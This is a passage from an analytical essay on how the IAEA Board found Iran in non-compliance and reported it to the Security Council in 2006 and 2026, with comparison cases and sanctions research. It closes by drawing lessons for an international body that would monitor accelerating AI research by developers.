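Goldschmidt and many American officials thought the delay had given Iran time and weakened the agency. A Western diplomat told Adler that if Iran got a bomb, "ElBaradei will have helped". ElBaradei feared that too much pressure would drive Iran out of the NPT and the inspectors out of Iran, as had just happened with North Korea. He also thought the Iranians were cooperating because they expected cooperation to keep them from being reported. Until August 2005, the three European governments also preferred to negotiate.

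The critics can point to what Iran did during the talks. In a speech that an Iranian journal published in 2005, Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, said the country had been installing equipment at the Isfahan conversion plant while it talked to the Europeans. When Iran ended the suspension there, the plant was ready to operate. Iran also made its largest promises in October 2003 and November 2004, shortly before important Board meetings, and each time the Board put off a finding.

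However, Iran enriched no uranium in its centrifuges from late 2003 until February 2006, and it acted as if the additional protocol were in force. Almost all of its growth in enrichment came after the report. The report may not have caused this growth, since a more hardline government had come to power in the meantime. But the size of the programme in 2013 is unlikely to be mainly the result of a period when the centrifuges were idle.

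ElBaradei's prediction was half right. Iran ended the extra access within days of the report, but it did not expel the inspectors. His prediction might have been more accurate in 2003, when the US army had just overthrown Iraq's government and Iran had more reason to fear that a report would lead to war.

An earlier report would probably not have achieved much at the Council either. China and Russia still opposed a report in September 2005, after Iran had broken the suspension. In November 2003 Iran had just promised to cooperate, and the Council's members had recently been bitterly divided over Iraq, so the first postponement was reasonable. The one in November 2004 is harder to defend, because Iran had already broken its first agreement with the Europeans.

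In 2003 the Board could also have found Iran in non-compliance and postponed only the report to the Security Council, as it did two years later. That would have put the breaches on record as non-compliance while keeping the threat of a report. Iran might have cancelled the Tehran agreement in response. But after the finding of September 2005, Iran threatened to stop applying the additional protocol and did so only once the Board voted for the report. That suggests Iran feared the report much more than the finding.

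### The 2015 deal

ElBaradei blamed the failure of the talks largely on Western governments, which had insisted that Iran not run a single centrifuge. American officials replied that Iran had wanted industrial enrichment all along and had used the talks to get it. Both accounts may be partly true, since an Iran determined to enrich uranium would have rejected the European offer anyway.

The six governments that had negotiated the compromise of January 2006 eventually dropped their demand that Iran not enrich uranium. In November 2013 they made an interim agreement with Iran, whose president was now Rouhani. On 14 July 2015 they and the European Union concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium at Natanz with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. For 15 years, it could not enrich above 3.67 per cent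 or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride. It would also rebuild the unfinished reactor at Arak so that it could not produce much plutonium, and apply the additional protocol again. In return, the other parties would lift most of their nuclear sanctions once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

The Security Council endorsed the deal six days later in Resolution 2231, which provided for ending the six earlier resolutions. It also included a procedure, known as snapback, that could restore the old UN sanctions without a new vote in favour of them, as happened in 2025.

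The deal also required the IAEA to complete its investigation of Iran's past weapons work. In his December 2015 report, Amano concluded that this work had been a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and stated that the agency had found no credible signs of it after 2009. He considered some of Iran's explanations implausible but, as Findlay observes, did not write of "non-compliance", "breaches" or even "serious concerns". On 15 December the Board closed its consideration of the matter without declaring that Iran had answered every question. It asked Amano to report every three months on whether Iran was keeping to the deal.

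## Finding made, report deferred: Iran in 2025 and 2026

The Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time on 12 June 2025, but did not vote to report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. In the 15 months between, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the earlier UN sanctions were restored through a separate process, and inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

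The 2015 nuclear deal had been failing for years by then. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018 (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Iran kept to the deal at first but later resumed activities that it prohibited. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

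The Board noted this stock with concern but based its finding on much older material that Iran had never declared. Iran had declared the stock, and a safeguards agreement requires a state to account for its enriched uranium but does not limit how far the state enriches it.

### Uranium traces at undeclared sites

Inspectors had found particles of man-made uranium at places where Iran had declared no nuclear work. The IAEA published the finding in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which names three sites: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency had concluded that all three belonged to a secret, organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Turquzabad had also held nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018. The items then disappeared from the site, and the IAEA does not know where they went.

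The accounts for uranium metal experiments at a laboratory between 1995 and 2000 also had a gap. In all these cases, the IAEA could not tell whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards.

Iran replied that it had declared everything it was required to. The Board had called for fuller cooperation in five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024, and Grossi had held high-level meetings in Tehran as recently as April 2025. In the June 2025 resolution, the Board accused Iran of cleaning up sites and giving inaccurate explanations.

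Traces more than 20 years old still mattered because some of the material might still exist, and the IAEA could not confirm that Iran's current declaration was complete without knowing what had happened to it. The Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance, and separately that the agency could not verify that no diversion had taken place. Neither finding required the Board to decide whether Iran was building a weapon.

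Nineteen of the 35 members voted for the resolution, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, and 11 members abstained. The 2005 finding had passed by 22 votes to 1.

The Board put off the report to the Council with the same phrase it had used in 2005, promising to "address the timing and content" later. It described the report as "required" under Article XII.C of the Statute and "provided for" in Iran's safeguards agreement.

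### The attack and the charge of a pretext

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, the day after the vote. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, near the end of the 12-day war.

Iran partly blamed the IAEA for the war. The National (2025) quotes Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, as saying that the allegations made at the agency had served "as a final pretext" for it. Javad Zarif, a former foreign minister, accused Grossi of "complicity in the death of innocents". Grossi answered that nobody could treat a Director General's report as a justification for military action. In an interview quoted in UNN's *IAEA denies its report supported Israel's strike on Iran*, he said it was "absolutely absurd" to call the report a green light for an attack. He also said that inspectors had seen nothing that would let them affirm that Iran was making a nuclear weapon.

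Iran's charge could mean that the finding caused the attack or that it helped justify it. The finding is unlikely to have caused the attack, because a bombing campaign of this size takes far more than a day to prepare. Israel may have chosen its date with the vote in mind, but the timing alone does not prove it.

The second has better support. On 17 June, five days before the American strikes, US Vice President JD Vance defended the case for military action by pointing out that the IAEA had found Iran in violation of its obligations. He added that the agency was "hardly a rightwing organization", according to Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA's credibility*. Vance was using the IAEA's reputation for neutrality to support his argument. Grossi's reply does not fully answer this, because he described what a report can properly justify, and a government can use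 a report for purposes its writers reject.

### What inspectors could no longer see

After the strikes, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors return to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but not to the bombed sites, which included all three enrichment plants known to have been operating.

Inspectors have also never seen a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it shortly before the bombing began on 13 June 2025, the day inspectors were due to visit. According to the Associated Press, the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

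The agency also could not confirm what had become of the highly enriched uranium. It believed that more than 200 kilograms remained at one site. Davenport thought that Iran had probably moved the stock into an underground facility at Isfahan, too deep for American bombs to destroy, and that strikes on the entrance had then made it inaccessible. The IAEA is normally supposed to check such material every month. The figure of 440.9 kilograms therefore dates from before the war and was 17 months old by November 2026. A figure that old would be of little use to an AI monitoring body, because the self-accelerating developer in the earlier example built its first three successor models in about 17 months.

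On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a procedure for restarting inspections. They did not publish the text. Grossi said it gave a "clear understanding" of how inspections would work, while Araghchi said the nature of the access was still to be discussed. European governments objected that the agreement set no dates for visits to the bombed sites. According to an IAEA report cited in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025), Iran never took any steps to carry out the agreement.

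### Sanctions return without a report

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had meanwhile started snapback, the procedure in Resolution 2231 for restoring the old UN sanctions. It works as follows:

1. A state that is party to the nuclear deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". It does not need a finding from the IAEA's Board.
2. The Council then has 30 days in which it can adopt a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
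3. That resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 apply again.

Snapback reversed the usual effect of the veto. China or Russia could normally block new sanctions, but under snapback Britain, France or the United States could block any attempt to keep the old ones lifted. No veto was needed on 19 September 2025, because only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, with nine members against and two abstaining. The sanctions returned on 28 September, along with the legal ban on Iranian enrichment.

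The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* summarises the legal dispute. Before the vote, Russia called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal and said there were no grounds for using snapback. Britain answered that the procedure required only a notification from one party. China traced the crisis to the American withdrawal of 2018. The British argument fits the procedure better, since Resolution 2231 was meant to work without a majority's agreement that Iran was at fault. China and Russia still maintain that snapback had no legal effect and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, along with the old sanctions.

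Before the vote, the Europeans had offered to delay snapback if Iran met its safeguards obligations, dealt with its uranium stockpile and resumed talks with the United States. Iran said it had made workable proposals of its own, and Araghchi suggested that France had been receptive but could not win American approval. Once the sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement, but it did not leave the NPT.

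In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Council, which then imposed sanctions. The sanctions came back in 2025, almost a year before the Board reported Iran again, so the Board was postponing a report whose most feared consequence had already occurred.

### Fifteen months of deferral

When the United States, Britain, France and Germany finally proposed the report in September 2026, they explained the delay in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They said that the Board had a "mandatory obligation" to report non-compliance. They then went through the five meetings at which it had not done so, each time to give Iran another chance:

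| Board meeting | For, against, abstaining | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Made the finding and put off the report |
| September 2025 | – | Put off the report |
| November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Asked the Director General to report on the restored UN resolutions, but did not report the non-compliance |
| March 2026 | – | Put off the report |
| June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Recalled the finding, demanded an account of the uranium and put off the report |
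| September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Reported Iran to the Council |

Iran responded to the November resolution by formally ending the Cairo agreement, which it had already called void. A second war began before the Board met in March. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The war also damaged nuclear facilities.

The resolution of 10 June 2026, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), widened the dispute. The Board now demanded complete information on Iran's declared nuclear material and access to verify it, as well as a remedy for the older breaches. The resolution refers to the finding of non-compliance made a year earlier, which the Arms Control Association mistakenly dates to the 2026 meeting. The Board again said it was ready to "address the timing and content" of the report.

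The Board could consistently accept that a report was mandatory and postpone it for 15 months, because the Statute sets no deadline. But the four governments also made the date depend on Iran's behaviour. In their June statement, also published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they first offered Iran "another opportunity to change course" and said the substance of the report was "in Iran's hands". If the report was mandatory, Iran's cooperation could have made it milder, perhaps a report for information like Libya's, but not unnecessary.

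The first postponement was clearly meant to help the negotiations between American and Iranian officials, which the Board expressly supported in its June 2025 resolution. Israel attacked Iran within a day, undoing that plan. The postponement of June 2026 was also defensible, because the United States and Iran were again close to an agreement. About a week later they signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported on 24 June that inspections were expected to go ahead.

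Between the June and September meetings, Iran gave inspectors no access to any declared nuclear facility. In the week of the September vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

The four governments concluded that patience had failed because Iran refused to cooperate. Their statement introducing the resolution does not mention the bombing, in which one of the four had taken part. In a second statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections but said that, according to the IAEA, no technical or nuclear safety reason still kept inspectors out.

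A simpler reason the postponements achieved so little is that an unsent report puts pressure on a state only if the state fears it. Iran had feared one in 2005, but by late 2025 it had already suffered the air strikes and the return of UN sanctions, so it had little more to fear from a report.

### The report of September 2026

The Board asked Grossi to send the Council and the General Assembly his latest report on Iran and three resolutions, the new one and those of June 2025 and June 2026, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). It also asked him to keep reporting before each quarterly meeting. The new resolution supports a diplomatic settlement and imposes no sanctions.

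Two more members voted in favour than in June, and two fewer abstained. The four sponsors listed 13 other governments as co-sponsors, up from 11, after Chile and Peru joined.

The Council already had most of the facts. Grossi had sent his September 2025 report to the Council and the Board at the same time, under Resolution 2231. The Board's November resolution continued this arrangement after the sanctions returned. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2026/8)* (2026), Grossi's report of 27 February, went to the Board "and, in parallel" to the Council. It covered the safeguards agreement as well as the UN resolutions. But the Council had not formally received the Board's judgment that Iran was in non-compliance.

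China, Iran and Russia objected to the "referral" in *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published on the website of Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna. They said that it lacked a legal basis, and that the 2025 finding was "politically motivated" and had "paved the way for attacks". They complained that the draft resolution did not mention the attacks. They also objected to Grossi's reports on the restored UN resolutions, which they considered unlawful because they did not accept snapback.

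Baghaei gave a fuller reason. He said there was no basis for a report because Iran had not been in non-compliance, and what the Board called violations were results of the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, because the Board made it the day before the first attack and it concerned Iran's conduct since 2019. The argument is stronger for the access that Iran has refused since then. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" while military operations continued, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

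Even so, the fighting does not fully explain why Iran withheld information. Iran could have told the IAEA where the Isfahan plant was, or what it knew about the location of its enriched uranium, without letting anyone visit either. After two rounds of air strikes, it may understandably have feared that such information would help its enemies choose targets. But distrust of other governments does not excuse a state from its duty under the safeguards agreement to declare nuclear material.

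Iran had warned two days before the vote that it would retaliate, but its mission's first response did not mention retaliation. In 2006 Iran had ended its voluntary cooperation at once. This time inspectors visited Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, as Iran had agreed before the vote, though it had little other access left to withdraw. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 24 September that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

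### The veto on the sanctions panel

The Council's dispute over snapback soon overshadowed the Board's report. On 10 September, a day after the vote in Vienna, China and Russia again rejected the legitimacy of the committee that oversees sanctions on Iran. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) describes their refusal as blocking the committee's work.

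A week later the Council voted on an American draft to extend the panel of experts that was supposed to monitor violations. The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that 11 members voted for the extension, two abstained, and China and Russia vetoed it. Russia said the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue when Resolution 2231 expired.

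Snapback could restore sanctions without a vote in favour of them, but extending the expert panel required an ordinary resolution, which a permanent member could veto. Russia had used its veto in the same way in 2024 to end the expert panel on North Korea. Western governments still regard the sanctions on Iran as binding, but the Council no longer has independent experts to report on who is breaking them.

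A 2022 rule requires the General Assembly to debate every veto within ten working days. At the debate on 1 October, covered in Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), China blamed the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations". The EU's representative answered that no state should prevent the Council from functioning properly. The Assembly can make permanent members explain a veto in public but cannot overturn it.

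### The Council in October and the Board in November

The Council met on the Board's report on 27 October, almost seven weeks after the vote. Grossi asked Iran to give the agency information and access "without any further delay" and called this Iran's legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He had made the same request to the Board for more than a year. The Council could have turned it into a new binding order only if China and Russia allowed it, and both held that the Iranian file was closed.

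Iran did not soften its position. In early November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was publicly threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also protested against a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, which it feared would endanger the confidentiality of the IAEA's work. But it affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards fully once legal and practical conditions allowed. The IAEA suggested that Iran consider "technical and gradual measures" to let inspectors return.

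When the Board met again on 19 November, Grossi reported that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at Bushehr. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said the agency had gone a year and a half without "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium, meaning an unbroken record of where it was and who had handled it. Najafi replied that holding Iran responsible for the interruption meant blaming the victim and not the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV.

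## What reporting to the Security Council achieved

The Board has reported six states to the Security Council since 1991, some of them more than once. Days in the table run from the Board's votes. The table leaves out the second and third reports on North Korea, which concerned a case already before the Council.

| State and year of report | Who exposed the breach | Days from finding to report | Days from report to first Council resolution | Outcome |
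|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors acting under Council orders after a war | 0 | 28 | Programme dismantled under orders that predated the report |
| Romania, 1992 | Its own new government | 0 | No resolution | Breach already corrected |
| North Korea, 1993 | IAEA inspectors, from samples | 0 | 40 | Left the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon |
| Libya, 2004 | Libya itself, after secret talks with Britain and the United States | 0 | No resolution, but a statement after 43 days | Programme already renounced |
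| Iran, 2006 | An opposition group, then inspectors | 133 | 177 | Expanded enrichment, then accepted limits in 2015 |
| Syria, 2011 | Israel, by bombing the site, then US intelligence | 0 | No resolution | No Council action; a new government gave access in 2025 |
| Iran, 2026 | IAEA inspectors, from uranium traces | 454 | None by 5 December, after 87 days | Most inspections still blocked |

Iran was the only case in which the Board found non-compliance and reported it to the Council in separate steps. The Council sometimes adopted a resolution quickly, but a resolution does not have to include penalties. The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran 322 days after the 2006 report. It first imposed them on North Korea 4,944 days after the first report on that country, in response to a nuclear test.

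### Iraq and Syria

The report on Iraq had little to do with the outcome there, which looks like the clearest success in the table. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre that the inspectors visited. After Iraq's defeat, the Council passed Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, which ordered Iraq to give up all material usable in nuclear weapons. The IAEA was to remove or destroy what it found. The trade embargo that the Council had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait remained in force.

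In late June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in early July. On 18 July, 106 days after the Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm, the Board found Iraq in non-compliance and reported it to the Council. In Resolution 707 of 15 August, the Council condemned the non-compliance and told Iraq to stop almost all nuclear work.

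The report gave the Council another breach to cite, but the embargo, the inspectors' special powers and the threat of force were already in place. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the American-led invasion of 2003, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

The report on Syria came too late to stop the suspected reactor, which Israeli aircraft had destroyed in September 2007. The United States published its evidence the following April. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles, but Syria refused to let them return. On 9 June 2011, almost four years after the air strike, the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. China and Russia voted against. The Council discussed the case in private in July and took no action.

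Civil war was developing in Syria by then, and the government did not cooperate fully with the investigation in the following years. President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024. In June 2025 the new government let inspectors take samples at a site thought to be connected with the reactor, so in Syria, as in Romania, a change of government helped the inspectors more than the Council had.

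### Getting the Council to agree

A report can restore compliance through the Council only if the Council agrees on measures, the measures hurt the state, the state would rather comply than endure them, and inspectors have enough access to confirm that it has complied. If each of these four conditions independently had a 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be only about 24 per cent.

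The Council failed to agree on North Korea in 2003 and on Syria in 2011. The strength of the evidence does not explain when the Council agrees. The measurements that contradicted North Korea's declaration in 1993 were at least as damaging as the evidence against Iran in 2006, but Iran faced sanctions within 11 months.

By 2026 the Council's members could not agree on whether Iran was on its agenda. Russia, which considers the file closed, joined China in blocking the Council's programme of work for March, according to a United Nations transcript. In June the two countries opposed holding a meeting on Iran. They lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to a United Nations meeting record, and they could not veto the decision because it was procedural. The United States complained at the meeting that two members were also holding up a regular report from the committee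 that oversees the sanctions.

The Board's report in September does not seem to have changed any votes in the Council. Eight days later, China and Russia vetoed the sanctions panel in a vote of 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). The governments had voted the same way before the report, though on a different question. Anadolu reports that the United States then said it would stop trying to set up the panel and would concentrate on finding a chair for the committee and updating the list of sanctioned people and companies.

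### Sanctions that hurt

The UN sanctions on Iran were fairly narrow. Most of the economic damage came from US and EU sanctions, which went much further in 2012 by targeting Iran's oil sales and banks. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013.

The Council's measures still helped make these sanctions possible. In Resolution 1929 of 2010, the Council noted a potential connection between Iran's energy revenue and the funding of its nuclear work, and Western governments used this to justify sanctions that went further than the Council's. So the UN sanctions may have hurt Iran more by helping other governments justify their own sanctions than through the restrictions they imposed directly.

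Sanctions have less effect when powerful states ignore them. In an editorial carried by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, the American ambassador accused Russia of repeatedly buying short-range missiles from Iran and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Both would breach the restored resolutions, which Russia does not recognise.

One of the most detailed studies of UN sanctions, *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), suggests that they seldom force a change of policy. In it, Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho present an international research group's work on the UN's targeted sanctions between 1991 and 2013, which restricted particular people, companies, goods or sectors rather than imposing a complete embargo. The researchers divided 23 sets of country sanctions into 63 episodes because the Council often changed its demands or measures along the way.

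They then asked whether the sanctions had achieved any of three purposes. An episode counted as a success only if the Council had largely achieved its aim and the UN sanctions had contributed substantially to the result:

- Sanctions coerced the target into changing its behaviour about 10 per cent of the time.
- They constrained it, for instance by making weapons harder to obtain, about 28 per cent of the time.
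- They signalled disapproval effectively about 27 per cent of the time.

These figures do not give the odds that an IAEA report will work, because most of the episodes concerned armed conflicts and the researchers had to judge how much the sanctions had contributed alongside negotiations and, often, other governments' sanctions. But the gap between coercing and constraining also appears in the nuclear cases. UN sanctions probably slowed Iran's centrifuge programme and made it more expensive, but they did not stop its growth.

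### When a government accepts the cost

North Korea's leaders have lived with sanctions since 2006 and kept building weapons. They may believe that the weapons keep them in power, and few economic penalties could outweigh staying in power. Iran's aims were less extreme, but it refused for years to stop enriching uranium. Findlay calls the IAEA's reporting on the Council's enrichment ban "pointless", because Iran had indicated from the start that it would never accept the ban. In his view, good reporting cannot prevent a crisis unless the state has made a strategic decision to comply.

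Iran accepted limits in 2015 only after the other governments had dropped their demand that it stop enriching. Sanctions may well have persuaded Iran to negotiate, but they did not get the Council what it had originally ordered. A report is therefore more likely to work if the state can accept the demand attached to it.

The state also has to believe that compliance will end the punishment. Iran had reason to doubt this after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, because, according to the Congressional Research Service, official reports indicated until July 2019 that Iran was complying with it. Iraq had similar reason for doubt in the 1990s, when senior American officials suggested that the embargo should last as long as Saddam Hussein ruled.

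Libya's case seemed to show the opposite. Goldschmidt lists what happened after the IAEA reported Libya to the Council "for information purposes only". The United States stopped applying one of its main sanctions laws to Libya the next month and took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. France discussed nuclear cooperation, and Libya joined the Security Council in January 2008.

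In 2011, however, a rebellion backed by NATO air strikes overthrew Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country defenceless. The air campaign was unrelated to the IAEA's report, but other governments could conclude that a state which gives up its programme loses its protection.

### Losing the inspectors

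Pressure can also lead a state to restrict the access the IAEA needs to confirm that it has complied, as happened in North Korea and, to a lesser degree, in Iran after 2006. Iran has often responded to criticism by restricting monitoring or announcing plans to expand enrichment, even after resolutions that did not involve the Council. After the Board criticised it in June 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to remove all the equipment installed to monitor the 2015 deal. After another critical resolution in November 2024, it announced that it would start up a large number of advanced centrifuges. On the day of the 2025 finding, it announced a new enrichment plant and more powerful centrifuges for Fordow. An AI monitoring body that relied on a developer's cooperation could likewise lose access to the records it needed just after issuing a warning.

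But Iran has sometimes cooperated more under pressure. In August 2007, after two rounds of UN sanctions, it agreed with the IAEA on a plan to resolve outstanding questions. According to the Congressional Research Service, they resolved most of these, but not the question of possible weapons work. Sanctions may have contributed to this progress, but they had not restored the IAEA's access under the additional protocol.

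By 2026 inspectors had lost so much access that nobody could check whether Iran was obeying the Council's oldest demand, to stop enriching uranium. In March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment after the bombing of June 2025. In September Britain told the Council that Iran was accelerating enrichment, according to Anadolu. Grossi had reported in June that the IAEA could not provide any information on the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, or on whether enrichment had stopped. If it had, the bombing was a more likely cause than the Council's resolutions.

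The last condition also conflicts with the second. Harsher measures increase the penalty for non-compliance, but they also give the state more reason to retaliate against inspectors. The Council therefore cannot improve its chances simply by imposing heavier sanctions.

### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Some of the reported states returned to compliance, but not necessarily because of the reports. Romania and Libya had already corrected their breaches, and Iraq had lost a war. Iran accepted the 2015 deal under heavy American and European sanctions, after electing a new president and receiving a better offer.

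Comparing reported states with the others would be just as misleading, because the Board tends not to report states that have made small mistakes and are cooperating. The reported group therefore contains most of the governments that were determined to resist. The comparison would make reporting appear harmful, since South Korea and Egypt resolved their cases without a report, while North Korea went on to build a bomb after three reports.

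There are also too few cases to show whether reporting works. Suppose six similar states each had a 30 per cent chance of returning to compliance if the Board did nothing and a 60 per cent chance if it reported them. Three or more would comply about 82 per cent of the time with reports and about 26 per cent of the time without them. Even a doubling of the chances could easily go unnoticed, and the real cases are much less alike than these six.

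The threat of a report to the Security Council may also achieve more than the report itself. Iran made its largest early concessions while it was trying to avoid one. It made promises in autumn 2003 and confirmed them to the IAEA on the day of ElBaradei's critical report. Goldschmidt considers these promises the main reason the Board did not report Iran to the Council that November. A count of reports would miss this effect, because Iran made these concessions before the Board had reported it.

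American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. That pressure included the possibility of a report to the Security Council, the European negotiations, and the American army that had just occupied Iraq. We cannot tell from the timing how much each contributed.

### Facts, legal authority and deterrence

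A report can be worth making even if it does not bring the accused state back into compliance. The simplest reason is that it puts an official judgment on record. Wells Griffith, the US ambassador to the IAEA, made a similar case for the 2026 report. According to the Arms Control Association, he said it was necessary to send the message that "safeguards obligations are not optional".

There is good evidence that governments use the record. In 1991 the Council cited the Board's finding when it condemned Iraq. In 2025 the American vice president cited another finding to defend military action against Iran, which shows that the Board cannot control what others do with its judgments. The record would exist even without a report to the Council, since the Board now publishes its main resolutions on Iran. A report adds formal notice, which makes it harder for Council members to say that the matter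 is not the Council's concern, although China and Russia still said so in 2026.

There is a stronger case that reporting added legal authority. The 2006 report led to binding orders and sanctions. Snapback restored these 19 years later, long after the Board had closed the original investigation.

The Security Council can act without a report from the IAEA. It acted on its own judgment when it ordered Iraq to disarm in 1991 and punished North Korea for its nuclear test in 2006. But governments outside a dispute can more easily accept a judgment by the IAEA's Board as a reason to act than an accusation from the United States or Britain. The Board's judgment probably helped win Chinese and Russian votes against Iran in 2006, though Iran's decision to restart its centrifuge work also helped.

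Deterrence is the hardest benefit to demonstrate, because a government that decides against a secret programme rarely announces it. South Korea's campaign in 2004 to avoid a report shows that at least one government feared being labelled non-compliant. But South Korea had already carried out its experiments by then, so the campaign does not show that this fear had stopped anyone from breaking the rules.

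Research on American sanctions provides better evidence. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller examined a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and the sanctions the United States imposed over nuclear programmes. He found that sanctions did little to stop weapons programmes already under way. But from the late 1970s, when American law made the threat of sanctions credible, states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start a weapons programme. Most governments that went ahead had little to lose from sanctions, so sanctions looked less effective than they were.

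This is a good reason not to judge reporting only by North Korea and Iran. But Miller studied the threat of losing American trade and protection, which the United States can carry out alone. An IAEA report leads to UN sanctions only if no permanent member vetoes them, so its deterrent effect is probably weaker, especially on states that China or Russia would protect. That effect may have weakened further after the 2026 report, because the Council imposed no new penalty on Iran in the next three months.

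## What an international body would have to find about AI research

When the Board reported North Korea and Iran to the Security Council, it accused each of breaking a safeguards agreement it had signed. A developer whose AI research began to accelerate itself might break no agreement, because no treaty limits the speed of AI research or requires developers to report it to an international body. A monitoring body could still establish that research had sped up, but it could not call this non-compliance until states had agreed on what compliance required.

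### Three possible findings

An agreement on AI research could allow three kinds of finding, each of which depends on a different obligation:

| Finding | What the agreement must require | What the body must show |
|---|---|---|
| A developer passed an agreed limit | Research stays below a stated pace, or below a stated amount of some resource | A measurement above the limit, allowing for error |
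| A developer withheld required data or gave false data | Developers keep certain records and hand them over in full | A missing record, a refused request, or records that contradict each other |
| The body cannot verify that the limit holds | A limit, and enough access to check it | Doubt that remains after the body has done the checks open to it |

The body could most easily establish that data had been withheld, because it would not need a theory of how AI research speeds up. States could agree on a duty to supply records even if they could not agree on a limit on acceleration. But with only that duty in place, a developer could hand over perfect records of research that was accelerating sharply, and the body could do no more than report the acceleration.

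A limit would solve that problem but would be much harder to write. Negotiators would have to choose what to measure, which earlier period to compare it with, and how much error to tolerate. Paragraph 19 lets the IAEA's Board act on an inability to verify, but that ground also needs a limit, because without one there is nothing to verify.

The obligations would fall on states, because developers do not sign treaties. Each state would need national laws to make its developers comply. If a developer had its researchers in one country and its data centres in another, each government could claim that the other was responsible.

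### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest thing to such an inspection so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic develops the Claude models.

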